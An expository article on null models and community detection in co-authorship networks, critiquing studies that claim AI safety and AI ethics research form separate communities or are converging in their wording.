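Barnes and colleagues used this method on 5,348 computer scientists with 35,551 links. About 20% of the faculty were women, so random mixing would make roughly two-thirds of the links same-gender (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). After 1,000 shuffles, they found no significant gender homophily for men or women, but strong evidence of racial homophily among White, East Asian and Indian faculty. Some earlier studies had found that men prefer to write with men. Barnes and colleagues suggest that those studies may not have controlled properly for the network's structure, or that computer science may be different.

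To rewire a network, a computer picks two links, say A–B and D–E, and swaps partners to make A–E and D–B. After many swaps, everyone has as many links as before but with random partners. Network scientists call this the configuration model. Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues (2016), in *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences*, trace the general idea to 1938, when Jacob Moreno and Helen Jennings studied 26 girls at a training school in New York State. Each girl had named three preferred dining companions. Moreno and Jennings drew up seven random versions by hand, with three choices per girl, and compared them with the girls' real choices. The null model used earlier for the invented university placed links on random pairs and ignored how many each person had, which Fosdick and colleagues consider too simple for most real networks.

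The two methods can disagree. Suppose safety and ethics have equal numbers of researchers, but safety researchers write so many more joint papers that they have 90% of the link ends. Shuffling spreads the researchers with many links evenly over both groups, which gives a baseline of about 0.5. Rewiring keeps them in their own group and gives a baseline of about 0.82. An observed homophily of 0.82 would suggest a deep divide compared with the shuffled baseline, but no divide compared with the rewired one.

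Coupling networks need a null model of their own, because two papers with long reference lists are likely to share a reference by chance, especially a widely cited one. In *Multiplex coupling*, Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano (2026) randomise which papers cite which references, but keep the length of each reference list and the number of times each reference is cited. Two papers count as close only if they are more similar than the same pair usually is in the randomised data.

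### A null model must keep what the study built in

The way a study connects, labels or selects its data can itself create a pattern. A null model must include the effects of these choices. Otherwise, the researcher will mistake a pattern created by the method for one that exists in the field.

Links in a co-authorship network are not independent, partly because researchers write papers in teams. A paper with six authors adds 15 links, one for each pair, so the six appear to form a tight circle. *Configuration Models of Random Hypergraphs* (Chodrow, 2019) measured this effect in geology with the clustering coefficient, the share of a person's pairs of co-authors who have also written together, averaged over everyone. The observed value was 0.820. When people were shuffled among the papers and each paper kept its number of authors, the value was still about 0.82, so team papers alone explained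 nearly all the clustering. Rewiring individual links instead gave 0.00035, because that method replaces every team with a set of two-author papers. Comparing the observed value with that figure would exaggerate how cliquish geologists are.

Labels can also create an apparent divide. Suppose a researcher labels each paper "safety" or "ethics" by tossing a coin, then gives authors the label of their papers. If every paper has three authors and nobody writes more than one, all the links join people with the same label, so homophily is 100%. Shuffling the authors' labels gives a baseline of about 50%, which makes the result look highly significant. The right null model shuffles the papers' labels and then relabels the authors. It also gives 100%, so the result is not evidence of a divide. The effect is usually weaker in real studies, where labels aren't random and authors write more than one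 paper, but it arises whenever a study sorts people by the same papers that link them.

A third source is a division in the data other than the one between the groups being compared. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Gender-based homophily in collaborations across a heterogeneous scholarly landscape*, construct an example with two fields, one mostly male and the other mostly female. Within each field, people write with the other gender slightly more often than the field's gender mix would predict, so the homophily score is negative. When the two fields are pooled, the score rises to 0.45 because people write with colleagues in their own field, and each field is mostly one gender.

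Wang and colleagues then examined 252,413 papers published between 1960 and 2011 in the digital library JSTOR. They measured gender homophily as the probability that a man's co-author is male minus the probability that a woman's co-author is male. The difference was 0.11 in the real data and 0.05 in a null model that kept the size of each team and swapped authors mostly within their own narrow field. Nearly half of the observed homophily could therefore arise without any preference for co-authors of one's own gender. Of 280 mid-sized fields, 157 had significant homophily when the null model ignored the narrow fields, but only 82 did when it accounted for them.

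A study of AI safety and AI ethics faces the same risk. If one community worked mainly on language models and the other mainly on credit scoring, a plain shuffle would make the ordinary separation between those specialities look like a divide between safety and ethics.

### When an algorithm looks for the groups

The tests above start with labels, but in community detection the researcher supplies only the network and an algorithm proposes the groups. Many algorithms search for the split with the highest modularity. The popular Louvain method starts with each node in its own group and moves a node into a neighbouring group whenever the move raises modularity. When no move raises it further, the method treats each group as a single node and repeats the process.

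This kind of search finds groups even in random networks. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, considered a random network of 200 nodes with about four links each. A random split into seven groups would put about eight links inside each group. But there are so many possible splits that one with about 36 links per group typically exists, and its modularity is roughly 0.49. That is higher than the 0.36 of the two triangles, which really are separate, and higher than the threshold of 0.3 to 0.4 above which researchers have often taken communities to be real.

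A study that searches countless splits for the one with the highest modularity must compare that score with the best score from the same search on a randomly rewired version of the network. A study that fixed its labels in advance doesn't need this correction, because the expected modularity of arbitrary labels is about zero.

Maximising modularity can also merge groups that are clearly separate. *Resolution limit in community detection* (Fortunato and Barthélemy, 2007) gives the example of a ring of 30 groups with five members each. Each member is linked to every other member of its group, and a single link joins each group to the next. Any sensible method should find 30 groups, which gives Q = 0.876. But merging neighbouring groups into 15 pairs gives Q = 0.888, so an algorithm that maximises modularity would merge them.

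This happens because the number of links modularity expects by chance between two groups depends on the size of the whole network. In a large network, the expected number between two small groups is so low that even one link counts as a strong connection. Fortunato and Barthélemy show that two equal groups joined by a single link can be merged if each has fewer than √(L/2) internal links, where L is the number of links in the network. In a network of 20,000 links the threshold is 100, so a team of 14 people who have all written with one another, and therefore share 91 links, could be merged with a neighbouring group. Groups with more outside links can be merged at much larger sizes. A community of alignment researchers might therefore appear as a separate group in a network of AI safety papers but not in a network of all machine learning, even though its members work with the same people.

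Even a perfect search can't identify the true groups from the links alone. Peel and colleagues prove that different processes, each with its own real groups, can produce exactly the same network. They illustrate the problem with a karate club of 34 members that split into two factions after a dispute. The club's network divides well into the two factions, but it also divides well into leaders and followers, and one standard model fits the leader-follower division better. Researchers still often treat the factions as the right answer and mark an algorithm down for missing them.

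Peel and colleagues also prove that no algorithm is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, though some methods may well be best for co-authorship networks. *Community detection in networks* (2014) compared the groups found by popular algorithms with known labels in a range of networks and found a poor match for every method. If an algorithm fails to separate safety researchers from ethics researchers, the labels may be irrelevant to who works with whom. But the algorithm may also have found another real division, such as between universities and companies, or performed badly, or the network may be too sparse to show any groups.

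### Better ways to find communities

One alternative to maximising modularity is statistical inference. A stochastic blockmodel assumes that the probability of a link between two people depends only on their groups, and the program looks for the groups that make the observed network most likely. Versions that penalise extra groups can find no communities in a network, which guards against finding them in noise. Blockmodels can also find patterns that modularity is not designed to detect, such as a busy core surrounded by people who rarely work with each other. According to *A Review of Stochastic Block Models and Extensions for Graph Clustering* (2019), a hierarchical version, with groups inside larger groups, also deals with the resolution limit.

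The groups a blockmodel finds depend on its assumptions. The simplest blockmodel divides the karate club into leaders and followers. A version that allows for some people having more links than others comes closer to the club's two factions. The second version is usually better for a co-authorship study, because a split between prolific and occasional authors is little evidence of whether two fields are separate.

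Some methods address the resolution limit by adding a setting to modularity that makes the algorithm look for smaller groups, but Xiang and Hu (2011), in *Limitation of multi-resolution methods in community detection*, show that this may break up large communities before the small ones become visible. The map equation, which is used to find groups where a random walker tends to stay for a long time, also has a resolution limit, but *Estimating the resolution limit of the map equation in community detection* (2014) calculates that in practice it is orders of magnitude smaller than modularity's. A quick check for any method is to run the algorithm again on each community separately.

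An algorithm such as Louvain can also give different groups when it visits the nodes in a different order. Aria and colleagues therefore run it several times and record how often each pair of linked papers ends up in the same group. They drop the links between papers that are together in fewer than half of the runs, then cluster again until all the runs agree. They also vary how many neighbours each paper has in the network and report how often each finding still appears. In artificial data with known groups, varying the number of neighbours exposed most of the cases in which one body of literature falsely seemed to have branched into several topics.

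A consensus across runs removes the effect of chance in any one of them, but the result still depends on the algorithm. In the astronomy comparison by Velden and colleagues, changing only the algorithm moved many of the boundaries between communities.

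## Does co-authorship show that AI safety and AI ethics are separate communities?

Co-authorship data suggest that researchers specialise in AI safety or AI ethics to some extent, but the best-known figures exaggerate the separation. Those figures come from *Mind the Gap!*, in which Roytburg and Miller built networks from 6,442 conference papers. They posted the study in December 2025 and published it in July 2026 in the proceedings of the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The results are the same in both versions. For publication, Roytburg and Miller added a link to their code and data and dropped the appendices, which included a table that weakens their case.

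### How the study sorts papers and authors

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from four large AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), five language processing venues, and three specialist conferences: FAccT, AIES and SaTML, which covers secure and trustworthy machine learning. The 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML were not out yet. Roytburg and Miller then used keyword lists and a language model to narrow the corpus to 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

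A paper's score is the number of safety keywords it matches divided by the total number of safety and ethics keywords it matches. A paper that matches three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. Roytburg and Miller call papers that score 1 "pure" safety, papers that score 0 "pure" ethics, and those in between mixed. They combine the scores of each author's papers to label the author in the same way. An author is mixed if they have at least one mixed paper, or at least one pure paper of each kind.

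The author network contains only 4,564 people, because Roytburg and Miller left out everyone with a single paper in the corpus. They thought that the network would otherwise be too sparse, and that the results would depend on how many one-paper authors each field had. Their totals also give the figures for the people they left out:

| Label | Papers | Authors with one paper | Authors with two or more papers |
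|---|---|---|---|
| Pure safety | 2,874 (44.6%) | 8,401 (52.1%) | 1,233 (27.0%) |
| Pure ethics | 2,959 (45.9%) | 6,261 (38.8%) | 1,003 (22.0%) |
| Mixed | 609 (9.5%) | 1,464 (9.1%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |
| All | 6,442 | 16,126 | 4,564 |

Authors with one paper get that paper's label, so about 9% of them are mixed, similar to the share of mixed papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% are mixed, so by the study's own definitions, just over half the people in the network have used both vocabularies.

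Researchers do still tend to stick to one vocabulary. If every author had drawn two papers at random from the corpus, 59% of authors would be mixed (1 − 0.446² − 0.459² = 0.59). With three papers each, 81% would be. The real figure is lower than either. The strength of this tendency depends on how many papers they wrote, which Roytburg and Miller don't report.

### What the 83.1% counts

Homophily is 83.1% in the author network and 71.2% in a second network, which links papers that share an author. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors who are "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". That is hard to believe, because 51% of the authors are mixed. Mixed authors would have to be involved in only 17% of the links, although they probably have more papers than pure authors, and so more co-authors.

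Homophily is 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, both lower than the global figure. Two groups are enough to produce this pattern, because a link between them lowers both group figures but counts only once in the global one. In the earlier example of two trios joined by one link, three of the four links involving each trio are internal (75%), compared with six of the seven links overall (86%). Another possible reason is that links between two mixed authors count as a third kind of link within a community, but the pattern alone doesn't establish this.

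The study's numbers fit this arithmetic. A safety figure of 73.5% implies about 2.8 links within safety for every link between the groups (0.735/0.265), and an ethics figure of 68.2% implies about 2.1 within ethics. That makes 4.9 internal links per cross-group link, so 83.1% of all links are internal (4.9/5.9). The same calculation works, within rounding, for all ten sets of homophily figures in the study. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have put each mixed author on one side or the other, probably the one closer to the author's score, although they don't describe this step. If so, someone with a score of 0.55 counts as a safety researcher, and many of the links "within" a community involve people who have worked on both subjects.

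The two-group arithmetic also yields a chance level, which the study's tables omit for homophily. About 47% of links are within safety, 36% within ethics and 17% between them. The safety side has 55.3% of the link ends and the ethics side 44.7%, so random mixing would produce a homophily of 0.553² + 0.447² = 0.506. The assortativity coefficient is then

r = (0.831 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) = 0.66,

slightly above the 0.62 that Newman calculated for race among couples in San Francisco.

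Comparing raw percentages can mislead when the number of groups differs, because with more groups, fewer links fall inside them by chance. In *Closing the Gap*, the newsletter writer bradleclerc compares the 83.1% with a figure of 64.8% for collaborations within disciplines in Brazilian science, from Lopes and colleagues (2020). The writer warns that the two are not directly comparable but still treats the lower figure as a sign of better connections between groups. If Brazilian science consisted of, say, eight equally active disciplines, 12.5% of links would fall within disciplines by chance and r would be 0.60, nearly as high as for safety and ethics.

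### Labels that create part of the divide

The scoring rule makes a direct link between a pure safety author and a pure ethics author impossible, however willing researchers are to collaborate. A pure safety author has only pure safety papers, and the same holds for ethics, so a joint paper would have to score both 1 and 0 for both authors to stay pure. If they write together, at least one of them becomes mixed. Roytburg and Miller don't list this among the study's limitations, but it follows from their definitions.

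The same rule affects mixed authors, because a joint paper moves the scores of all its authors in the same direction. Suppose a coin toss decides each paper's label, as in the earlier example, but everyone writes three papers instead of one and is assigned to the side with more of them. If a joint paper is labelled safety, each of its authors ends up on the safety side unless their other two papers are both labelled ethics, so the probability is 3/4. Two people who share one paper therefore land on the same side 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). The figure rises to 75% if they share two papers and 100% if they share all three.

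Shuffling the authors' labels, as Roytburg and Miller did, would again give a baseline of about 50%, because it separates the labels from the papers that determined them. In the real network, about 12% of the links (2 × 0.27 × 0.22) would then connect a pure safety author to a pure ethics author, which cannot happen under the scoring rule.

Their other null model, which rewires the links between authors, has the same flaw. It also breaks up team papers, which can reverse a finding. Chodrow showed that some networks look clustered compared with rewired networks but are significantly less clustered than random networks that keep the real team sizes.

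Shuffling authorships is safer when the label doesn't depend on what people publish. That is why Wang and colleagues could use it to study gender, but an author's safety label can change with every new paper.

The right null model, as in the earlier example, would shuffle the papers' scores and then relabel the authors, so that the baseline includes the built-in effect. That baseline would certainly be above 50%, and perhaps far above, since many researchers write several papers with the same colleagues. The observed 83.1% might be much higher than this baseline or only a little higher. The code and filtered data are now public, so anyone can run this test. Another option is to label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they did not write together.

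In co-authorship data from computer science conferences, men and women seem to differ in how they form teams, but *Combinatorial Characterizations and Impossibilities for Higher-order Homophily* (2021) proves that many of these differences are mathematically inevitable and would appear in any dataset. Reducing papers to links between people also causes problems. *Modeling Homophily in Exponential-Family Random Graph Models for Bipartite Networks* (2023) offers a way to measure homophily while keeping both kinds of node, which here would be authors and papers.

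Roytburg and Miller's paper network mostly avoids the problem, because a paper's label comes from its own keywords and doesn't depend on which other papers share its authors. Homophily in this network is 71.2%, against about 52% expected by chance, so r is 0.40, well below the 0.66 for authors. Roytburg and Miller attribute the lower homophily to a few bridge authors, whose work makes the literature look more integrated than the people who write it. The built-in effect may explain much of the difference instead.

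The paper network also has a weakness, because prolific authors dominate it. Someone with 20 papers adds 190 links, while someone with two adds one. It is still better evidence of specialisation than the author network. It indicates that people who have published on one subject are more likely than chance to publish on it again.

### Do a few people hold the two fields together?

Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields is fragile because it depends on a small elite. The top 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the paths between the fields, but this share is only slightly lower, at 52.9%, when the field labels are shuffled among authors. The same people would therefore lie on most of the paths between almost any two sets of authors in this network.

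Co-authorship networks normally depend on a few well-connected people. Newman's *Who is the best connected scientist?* examined networks built from papers of the late 1990s. In physics, an average of 64% of the shortest paths to a scientist ran through just one of that scientist's collaborators. *What holds AI safety together?*, a forum post by social science PhD students on 200 AI safety papers, describes a network that depends on a small group of researchers with several affiliations. If safety researchers are connected to each other through a few people, then the fact that a few people connect safety to ethics is weak evidence of a divide.

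To test how fragile the connection is, Roytburg and Miller deleted the authors with the most co-authors and measured the paths again. They write that connectivity fell far faster than in the null models. Their figures for the top 5% of authors do not support this:

| Authors deleted | Share of paths through the top 5% | With shuffled labels | With rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
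| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The share fell by 37 percentage points in the real network, 39 in the network with shuffled labels and 59 in the one with rewired links, so the real network was the most robust of the three by this measure.

The share of paths between the fields that ran through the top 1% fell to 0.0% after 100 deletions, probably only because the deletions had by then removed everyone in the original top 1%. The share also fell to zero in both null models. Roytburg and Miller treat the drop as a sign of extreme fragility, and bradleclerc took it to mean that the two communities became completely disconnected. But paths between the fields must have remained, since 81.8% of them ran through the top 5%.

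In their published abstract, Roytburg and Miller also mistakenly attribute more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers. The figure in their results is for 5% of authors.

Deleting well-connected authors also raised homophily among the remaining authors, from 83.1% to 90.7% after 400 deletions. Roytburg and Miller attribute this to the loss of people who bridge the two fields. Some of the rise would happen even if papers were labelled by coin toss, because authors with many co-authors tend to have many papers, so a single joint paper has less influence on their labels. With coin-toss labels, two people who share one paper have the same label 57% of the time if each has written five papers, compared with 62.5% if each has written three. Removing prolific authors therefore leaves pairs that are more likely to match. In the paper network, which has no such effect, equivalent deletions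 raised homophily less, from 71.2% to 74.7%.

### How far apart are the two groups?

If the fields were separate, it should take more steps to get from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher than to someone in the same field. Roytburg and Miller counted the pairs of authors that a chain of co-authors connects within a given number of steps. After five steps, they could connect 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels. This is the only reachability comparison in the published version. The December version also has a table with the figures for pairs within each field:

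| Steps | Safety-safety pairs | Ethics-ethics pairs | Safety-ethics pairs | Cross-field figure minus within-field average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% | −1.4 points (p < 0.05) |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% | −2.4 points (p < 0.01) |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% | −1.0 points (not significant) |

At both five and seven steps in the co-authorship network, an ethics researcher is more likely to be connected to a randomly chosen safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Safety researchers are unusually close to one another, while ethics researchers are far from everyone, including other ethics researchers. These figures would be different if the two communities were equally closed.

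The shuffled figure of 21.5% also seems to be a poor benchmark. Shuffling labels doesn't alter any paths, so the result should be close to the average for all pairs in the real network. Yet the average within the two fields at five steps is only 19.3%. Roytburg and Miller probably measured these distances between pure authors but shuffled the pure labels among all 4,564 authors. Mixed authors, who likely have more papers and more links, would then raise the shuffled figure. If so, part of the shortfall arises because pure authors are poorly connected in general. The shortfall is 4.6 points against the shuffled figure but 2.4 points against the within-field average.

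Some of the remaining gap comes from the scoring rule. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't be linked directly, so every path between them has to pass through at least one mixed author. This restriction affects short paths more than long ones, and the gap does shrink as longer paths are allowed. Safety-ethics pairs are 44% less likely than within-field pairs to be connected within three steps, 12% less likely within five, and 3% less likely within seven. But a real, modest separation could produce the same decline, so we can't use these figures to tell it apart from an effect of the scoring rule.

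Roytburg and Miller also calculated distances that shrink with repeated collaboration, so two people with four joint papers are a quarter as far apart as two people with one. By this measure, 80% of safety pairs are within a distance of 6.0, while the distance that covers 80% of safety-ethics pairs is longer. But safety researchers are the better-connected group, so using them as the baseline makes the gap look as large as possible. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that the average distances are similar.

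### Both subjects, but seldom in the same paper

Mixed papers are rare however the study labels authors. Only 609 of the 6,442 papers (9.5%) match keywords from both lists, although 51% of the authors with at least two papers are mixed. Many researchers apparently write about safety in one paper and ethics in another. The 9.5% needs some caution, because a paper that matches only one keyword is pure by definition. If most abstracts match only one or two keywords, few could be mixed.

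Ordinary specialisation may also explain some of the separation. About a third of the papers come from language processing venues, and another fifth from FAccT and AIES. The study classifies by keyword, so someone who works on hate speech counts as an ethics researcher, and someone who works on out-of-distribution data (inputs unlike those a system was trained on) counts as a safety researcher. These two would have little reason to write together even if nobody disagreed about AI risk.

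Wang and colleagues still found significant homophily in 20 of 24 disciplines after controlling for narrow fields in their gender data. They found it in only 124 of 1,450 narrow fields, partly because small fields provide less statistical power. A researcher could apply a similar control to safety and ethics by shuffling the papers' scores only within the same conference and year.

The networks pool all six years of papers, so they can't show whether the fields are moving apart or together, though Roytburg and Miller write of a "growing schism". Nearly half of the papers date from 2024 and 2025, so the result mostly describes recent work. Roytburg and Miller point out that it also describes established authors better than newcomers, because the network leaves out the four-fifths of authors who had only one paper in the corpus. They also note that the corpus excludes journals, company reports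 and preprints, and that different definitions of safety and ethics might give different results.

They chose co-authorship over citations because they consider it the most direct sign of collaboration and think citations are noisy. The drawback is that a safety researcher who reads every FAccT paper but writes only with safety colleagues looks just as isolated as one who has never heard of FAccT.

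Co-authorship also cannot explain why people work apart. Roytburg and Miller suspect that two disputes are responsible. Some ethics researchers argue that speculation about future catastrophe diverts money and attention from people whom AI already harms. The opposing complaint is that demands for justice or inclusivity are often too vague for engineers to act on. People do make both arguments, but the network contains no information about motives, and shared employers or conference travel budgets could produce the same links.

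Besides the joint conference tracks, Roytburg and Miller propose shared benchmarks and shared methods. A benchmark might test whether a model both resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards, and treats different groups fairly. Ethics researchers could use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to audit models for bias. Safety researchers could use participatory design, in which the people a system affects help to shape it, to decide which human values scalable oversight should protect. These two proposals fit the data better than a rule that safety and ethics researchers must write together, because many authors already publish on both subjects but the corpus lacks papers that combine them.

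## Does growing similarity of text show that fields are converging?

Researchers who never write papers together may still take up each other's questions, and the wording of their papers may show signs of this. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, the abstracts of AI safety papers have become more like those of AI ethics papers, which suggests to them that a "semantic convergence" may be under way. But similarity can also rise because both fields have started writing about language models, because the safety papers come from different sources in different years, or because researchers in both fields edit their abstracts with the same AI tools, and their similarity measure can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

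### How the study measured similarity

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,550 papers. The 1,770 ethics papers are the proceedings of AIES (833 papers) and FAccT (937) since 2018. Of the 1,780 safety papers, 383 come from the pair's earlier review of mostly peer-reviewed work, and 1,397 come from the websites of 35 organisations and individual researchers. They left out papers that didn't focus on safety or that dealt with a single application, such as electrical grids.

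Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used the language model SentenceBERT to turn each paper's title and abstract into an embedding. For each year, they averaged the cosine similarity between every ethics paper and every safety paper. This average rose over time, but it can't show which field moved, so they also compared each year's papers with the average embedding of the other field's whole corpus. Safety papers moved towards the ethics average, but ethics papers showed no matching movement towards the safety average. The researchers plot these trends but don't state the size of the rise in similarity in the text.

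### Similarity can rise without any exchange

Suppose that in 2019 a typical safety abstract uses "reward" four times and "data" twice. A typical ethics abstract uses "fairness" four times and "data" twice, and a typical abstract from the rest of machine learning uses "accuracy" four times and "data" twice. By 2025, abstracts in all three groups also use "LLM" (large language model) four times. If we count only these words, the cosine similarity between safety and ethics rises from

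(2×2) / (√20 × √20) = 0.20

to

(2×2 + 4×4) / (√36 × √36) = 0.56.

Safety papers still never mention fairness, and ethics papers never mention reward. Both have also moved just as close to the rest of machine learning, because all three groups have taken up the same new subject. The result is different if safety abstracts also start using "fairness" twice each:

| Cosine similarity | 2019 | 2025, all add "LLM" | 2025, safety also adds "fairness" |
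|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and ethics | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Safety and other machine learning | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Ethics and other machine learning | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Safety and ethics have moved closer to each other than to other fields only in the last column. Embeddings are more sophisticated than word counts, but they also place two abstracts closer together when both are about language models.

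Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not compare either field with general machine learning papers from the same years, so we can't tell which 2025 column their result resembles. Some of their safety papers could also be classed as general machine learning. The most common risk label in the safety corpus was "suboptimal modeling choices", used 282 times, and the paper they cite as an example of work on malicious deepfakes is about a faster way to generate images.

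Other research suggests that the missing comparison matters. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measured how much the words in pairs of papers differed in each year from 2015 to 2025. In computer science, the average difference shrank almost linearly, and much of the similarity came from the papers' format rather than their topics. Safety and ethics papers would therefore probably have become somewhat more alike even without any special relationship between the two fields. But we can't subtract this trend from the safety and ethics result, because the two studies measured similarity differently.

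Format explains only part of the growing similarity between papers. *More of the same* (2026) found that the similarity extended to passages that express the same scientific idea. But *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) found that publications in major fields spread more evenly over some 3,000 topics after 2022, and that individual scientists became less concentrated in a single field. Papers can apparently become more alike in wording while the range of subjects widens.

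The average similarity between two fields also depends on how uniform each field is. If W₁ and W₂ are the average similarities within the two fields, and θ is the angle between their average embeddings, then

similarity between fields = √(W₁ × W₂) × cos θ.

Suppose the average similarity within each field (W₁ and W₂) rises from 0.20 to 0.30, while cos θ, the cosine of the angle between the two fields' average embeddings, stays at 0.8. The similarity between the fields then rises from 0.16 to 0.24, even though the angle has not changed. Dividing each year's between-field similarity by √(W₁ × W₂) would remove this effect.

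### The safety papers came from changing sources

The ethics papers come from the same two conferences throughout, but the safety papers don't have a fixed source. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched the websites of organisations partly to cover the latest work, so a larger share of the recent safety papers probably comes from those websites. The organisations include technical groups such as Redwood Research, but also the Centre for the Governance of AI, RAND and the UK AI Security Institute, the last of which did not exist before 2023. Papers on governance are likely to share words such as "audit" and "accountability" with FAccT papers.

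A change in the mix of papers could raise the average similarity by itself. Suppose technical safety papers have a similarity of 0.1 to ethics papers, and governance papers have a similarity of 0.4. If the share of governance papers grows from 10% to 40%, the average rises from 0.13 to 0.22, even though neither kind of paper has changed. This would be real convergence if safety researchers as a whole had turned to governance, but not if the collection had only started to include papers from more governance institutes.

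This explanation fits the direction of the movement, since the corpus that moved is the one whose sources changed. Shared vocabulary alone fits less well, because two fields that adopted the same words at the same rate should both have moved towards each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their choice of organisations may have introduced bias. They could check for this by repeating the calculation with only the organisations that published throughout the period.

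The ethics corpus may also cover more of the final year than the safety corpus does. The stated cut-off for collecting papers was 9 July 2025, but the ethics papers cited as examples include some from the AIES proceedings of October 2025.

### How far have AI tools changed scientific prose?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that the recent part of the rise may come from AI tools that make scientific writing more uniform. This is a serious possibility because such tools are now common. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, examined 1.2 million biomedical papers for words that chatbots overuse. They estimated how common each word would have been without AI by extending its trend from before ChatGPT. In December 2025, for example, 50% of abstracts contained "these", compared with a projected 33%. AI editing can add the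 word only to the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise lack it, so the 17-point difference means it affected at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%, of abstracts. With larger sets of words, the estimate rose to 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers. For 2023 as a whole, the estimate for abstracts was only 9%.

Holzwarth and colleagues also found that the words chatbots use unusually often used to be much rarer in papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers. By 2025, the difference had almost disappeared. The two groups of authors used the same tools, so their wording became more alike without their needing to read each other's work.

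Cong and Zhu (2025), in *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing*, estimated that authors had used GPT to revise about 22% of computer science abstracts by the end of 2023, the highest share of any field they studied. They also measured the cosine similarity between the words in abstracts by men and those in abstracts by women. After ChatGPT's release, similarity rose among abstracts that their classifier marked as GPT-revised but stayed stable among the others. They found the same pattern for native and non-native English speakers. Some of the similarity may come from how the abstracts were selected, because the classifier picks out abstracts written in GPT's style.

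Embeddings are meant to capture meaning and are less sensitive to style than word counts, but style can still affect them. Cong and Zhu had GPT revise 1,000 abstracts with instructions to preserve the core meaning, and the embeddings shifted. Their result doesn't show that AI revision brings safety and ethics papers closer together.

Changes in subject are also hard to separate from changes in style. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication* (2026) compared language processing papers from two periods. The phrase "capability of large language model" rose from 0.1 to 4.4 on the study's frequency scale, and "provide valuable insight into the" rose from 0.1 to 3.0. Both increases make papers more similar, though the first reflects a new subject and the second a new style.

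Even the word "align" doesn't always refer to AI alignment. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, compared trends before and after November 2022 in 638,937 preprint records, including 403,247 from arXiv's AI categories. Use of "align" turned upwards relative to its earlier trend in both AI and medical abstracts, although medical abstracts seldom use it to refer to the alignment of AI systems. Words also became longer, and sentence structures became simpler and less varied, relative to their earlier trends. They don't attribute these changes to AI tools, because the timing alone can't prove the cause.

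*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) found more AI-modified text in research areas where many papers cover similar topics. AI tools may make those papers more alike, or researchers in those areas may use the tools more.

Researchers could test the stylistic explanation in two ways. They could check whether safety and ethics papers were already growing more alike before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, since AI tools can't explain that part of the rise. They could also have one model rewrite every abstract with the same prompt, then recalculate the similarities. If the rise disappeared, style would probably account for most of it.

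### What the hand-coded categories add

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers by hand, which shows more directly whether the fields work on the same problems. They listed 60 ethics risks, 56 safety risks, 79 ethics remedies and 70 safety remedies. One of them then read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three risks and three remedies, first from its own field's lists and then from the combined lists. A safety paper with an ethics label, or an ethics paper with a safety label, counts as an overlap.

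Researchers in both fields study seven kinds of risk: a lack of explanations for how systems work, misspecified requirements, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, a lack of transparency about data, shifts in data, and malicious use. They also study how to learn people's preferences and how to defend systems against attacks. But safety researchers almost never use participatory methods, and ethics researchers don't study chain-of-thought monitoring (checking a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble).

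Researchers in the two fields can use the same term but study different questions. Ethics researchers typically want explanations of a system's behavior so that people can hold someone accountable when it fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. When studying open-weight models, which anyone can download, ethics researchers focus on accountability and safety researchers on misuse.

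Risks can also receive very unequal attention. Malicious use counts as a shared risk, but it accounts for only 33 of about 4,100 risk labels in the ethics corpus. About half of all labels in that corpus concern discrimination, exclusion and toxicity.

The amount of overlap depends on how broad the categories are, just as a topic model's results depend on the number of topics. It also depends on how annotators choose between categories that are nearly the same. The safety list has "jailbreaking" and the ethics list has "jailbreaking and cyberattacks", so an ethics paper about jailbreaks could get either label, but it counts as an overlap only if the annotator picks the safety label.

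Only one person labelled the papers, so it is unknown how often a second reader would have agreed. The annotator saw the papers and categories in random order, which reduces some biases but doesn't solve this problem. Annotators in Dönmez and Falenska's alignment survey needed practice to agree on even one yes-or-no question, and choosing among 265 categories is harder.

The reported overlaps also combine all the years, so they can't show whether the fields are converging. But the labelled data are public, so anyone could calculate the share of each year's papers that have a label from the other field. If that share rose, and a second annotator agreed with the labels, that would be better evidence of convergence than a rise in cosine similarity.

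### A growing field can look like a unified one

Researchers have also claimed that AI as a whole is converging. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024, divided into five subfields: general AI, computer vision, machine learning, language processing, and web search and information retrieval. They placed the papers on a flat map according to their text and drew the map separately for each period. The early maps have distinct patches, while the map for 2020 to 2024 has a dense core and blurred borders. The researchers interpret this change as integration and describe a denser citation network as the "systematic unification" of AI research.

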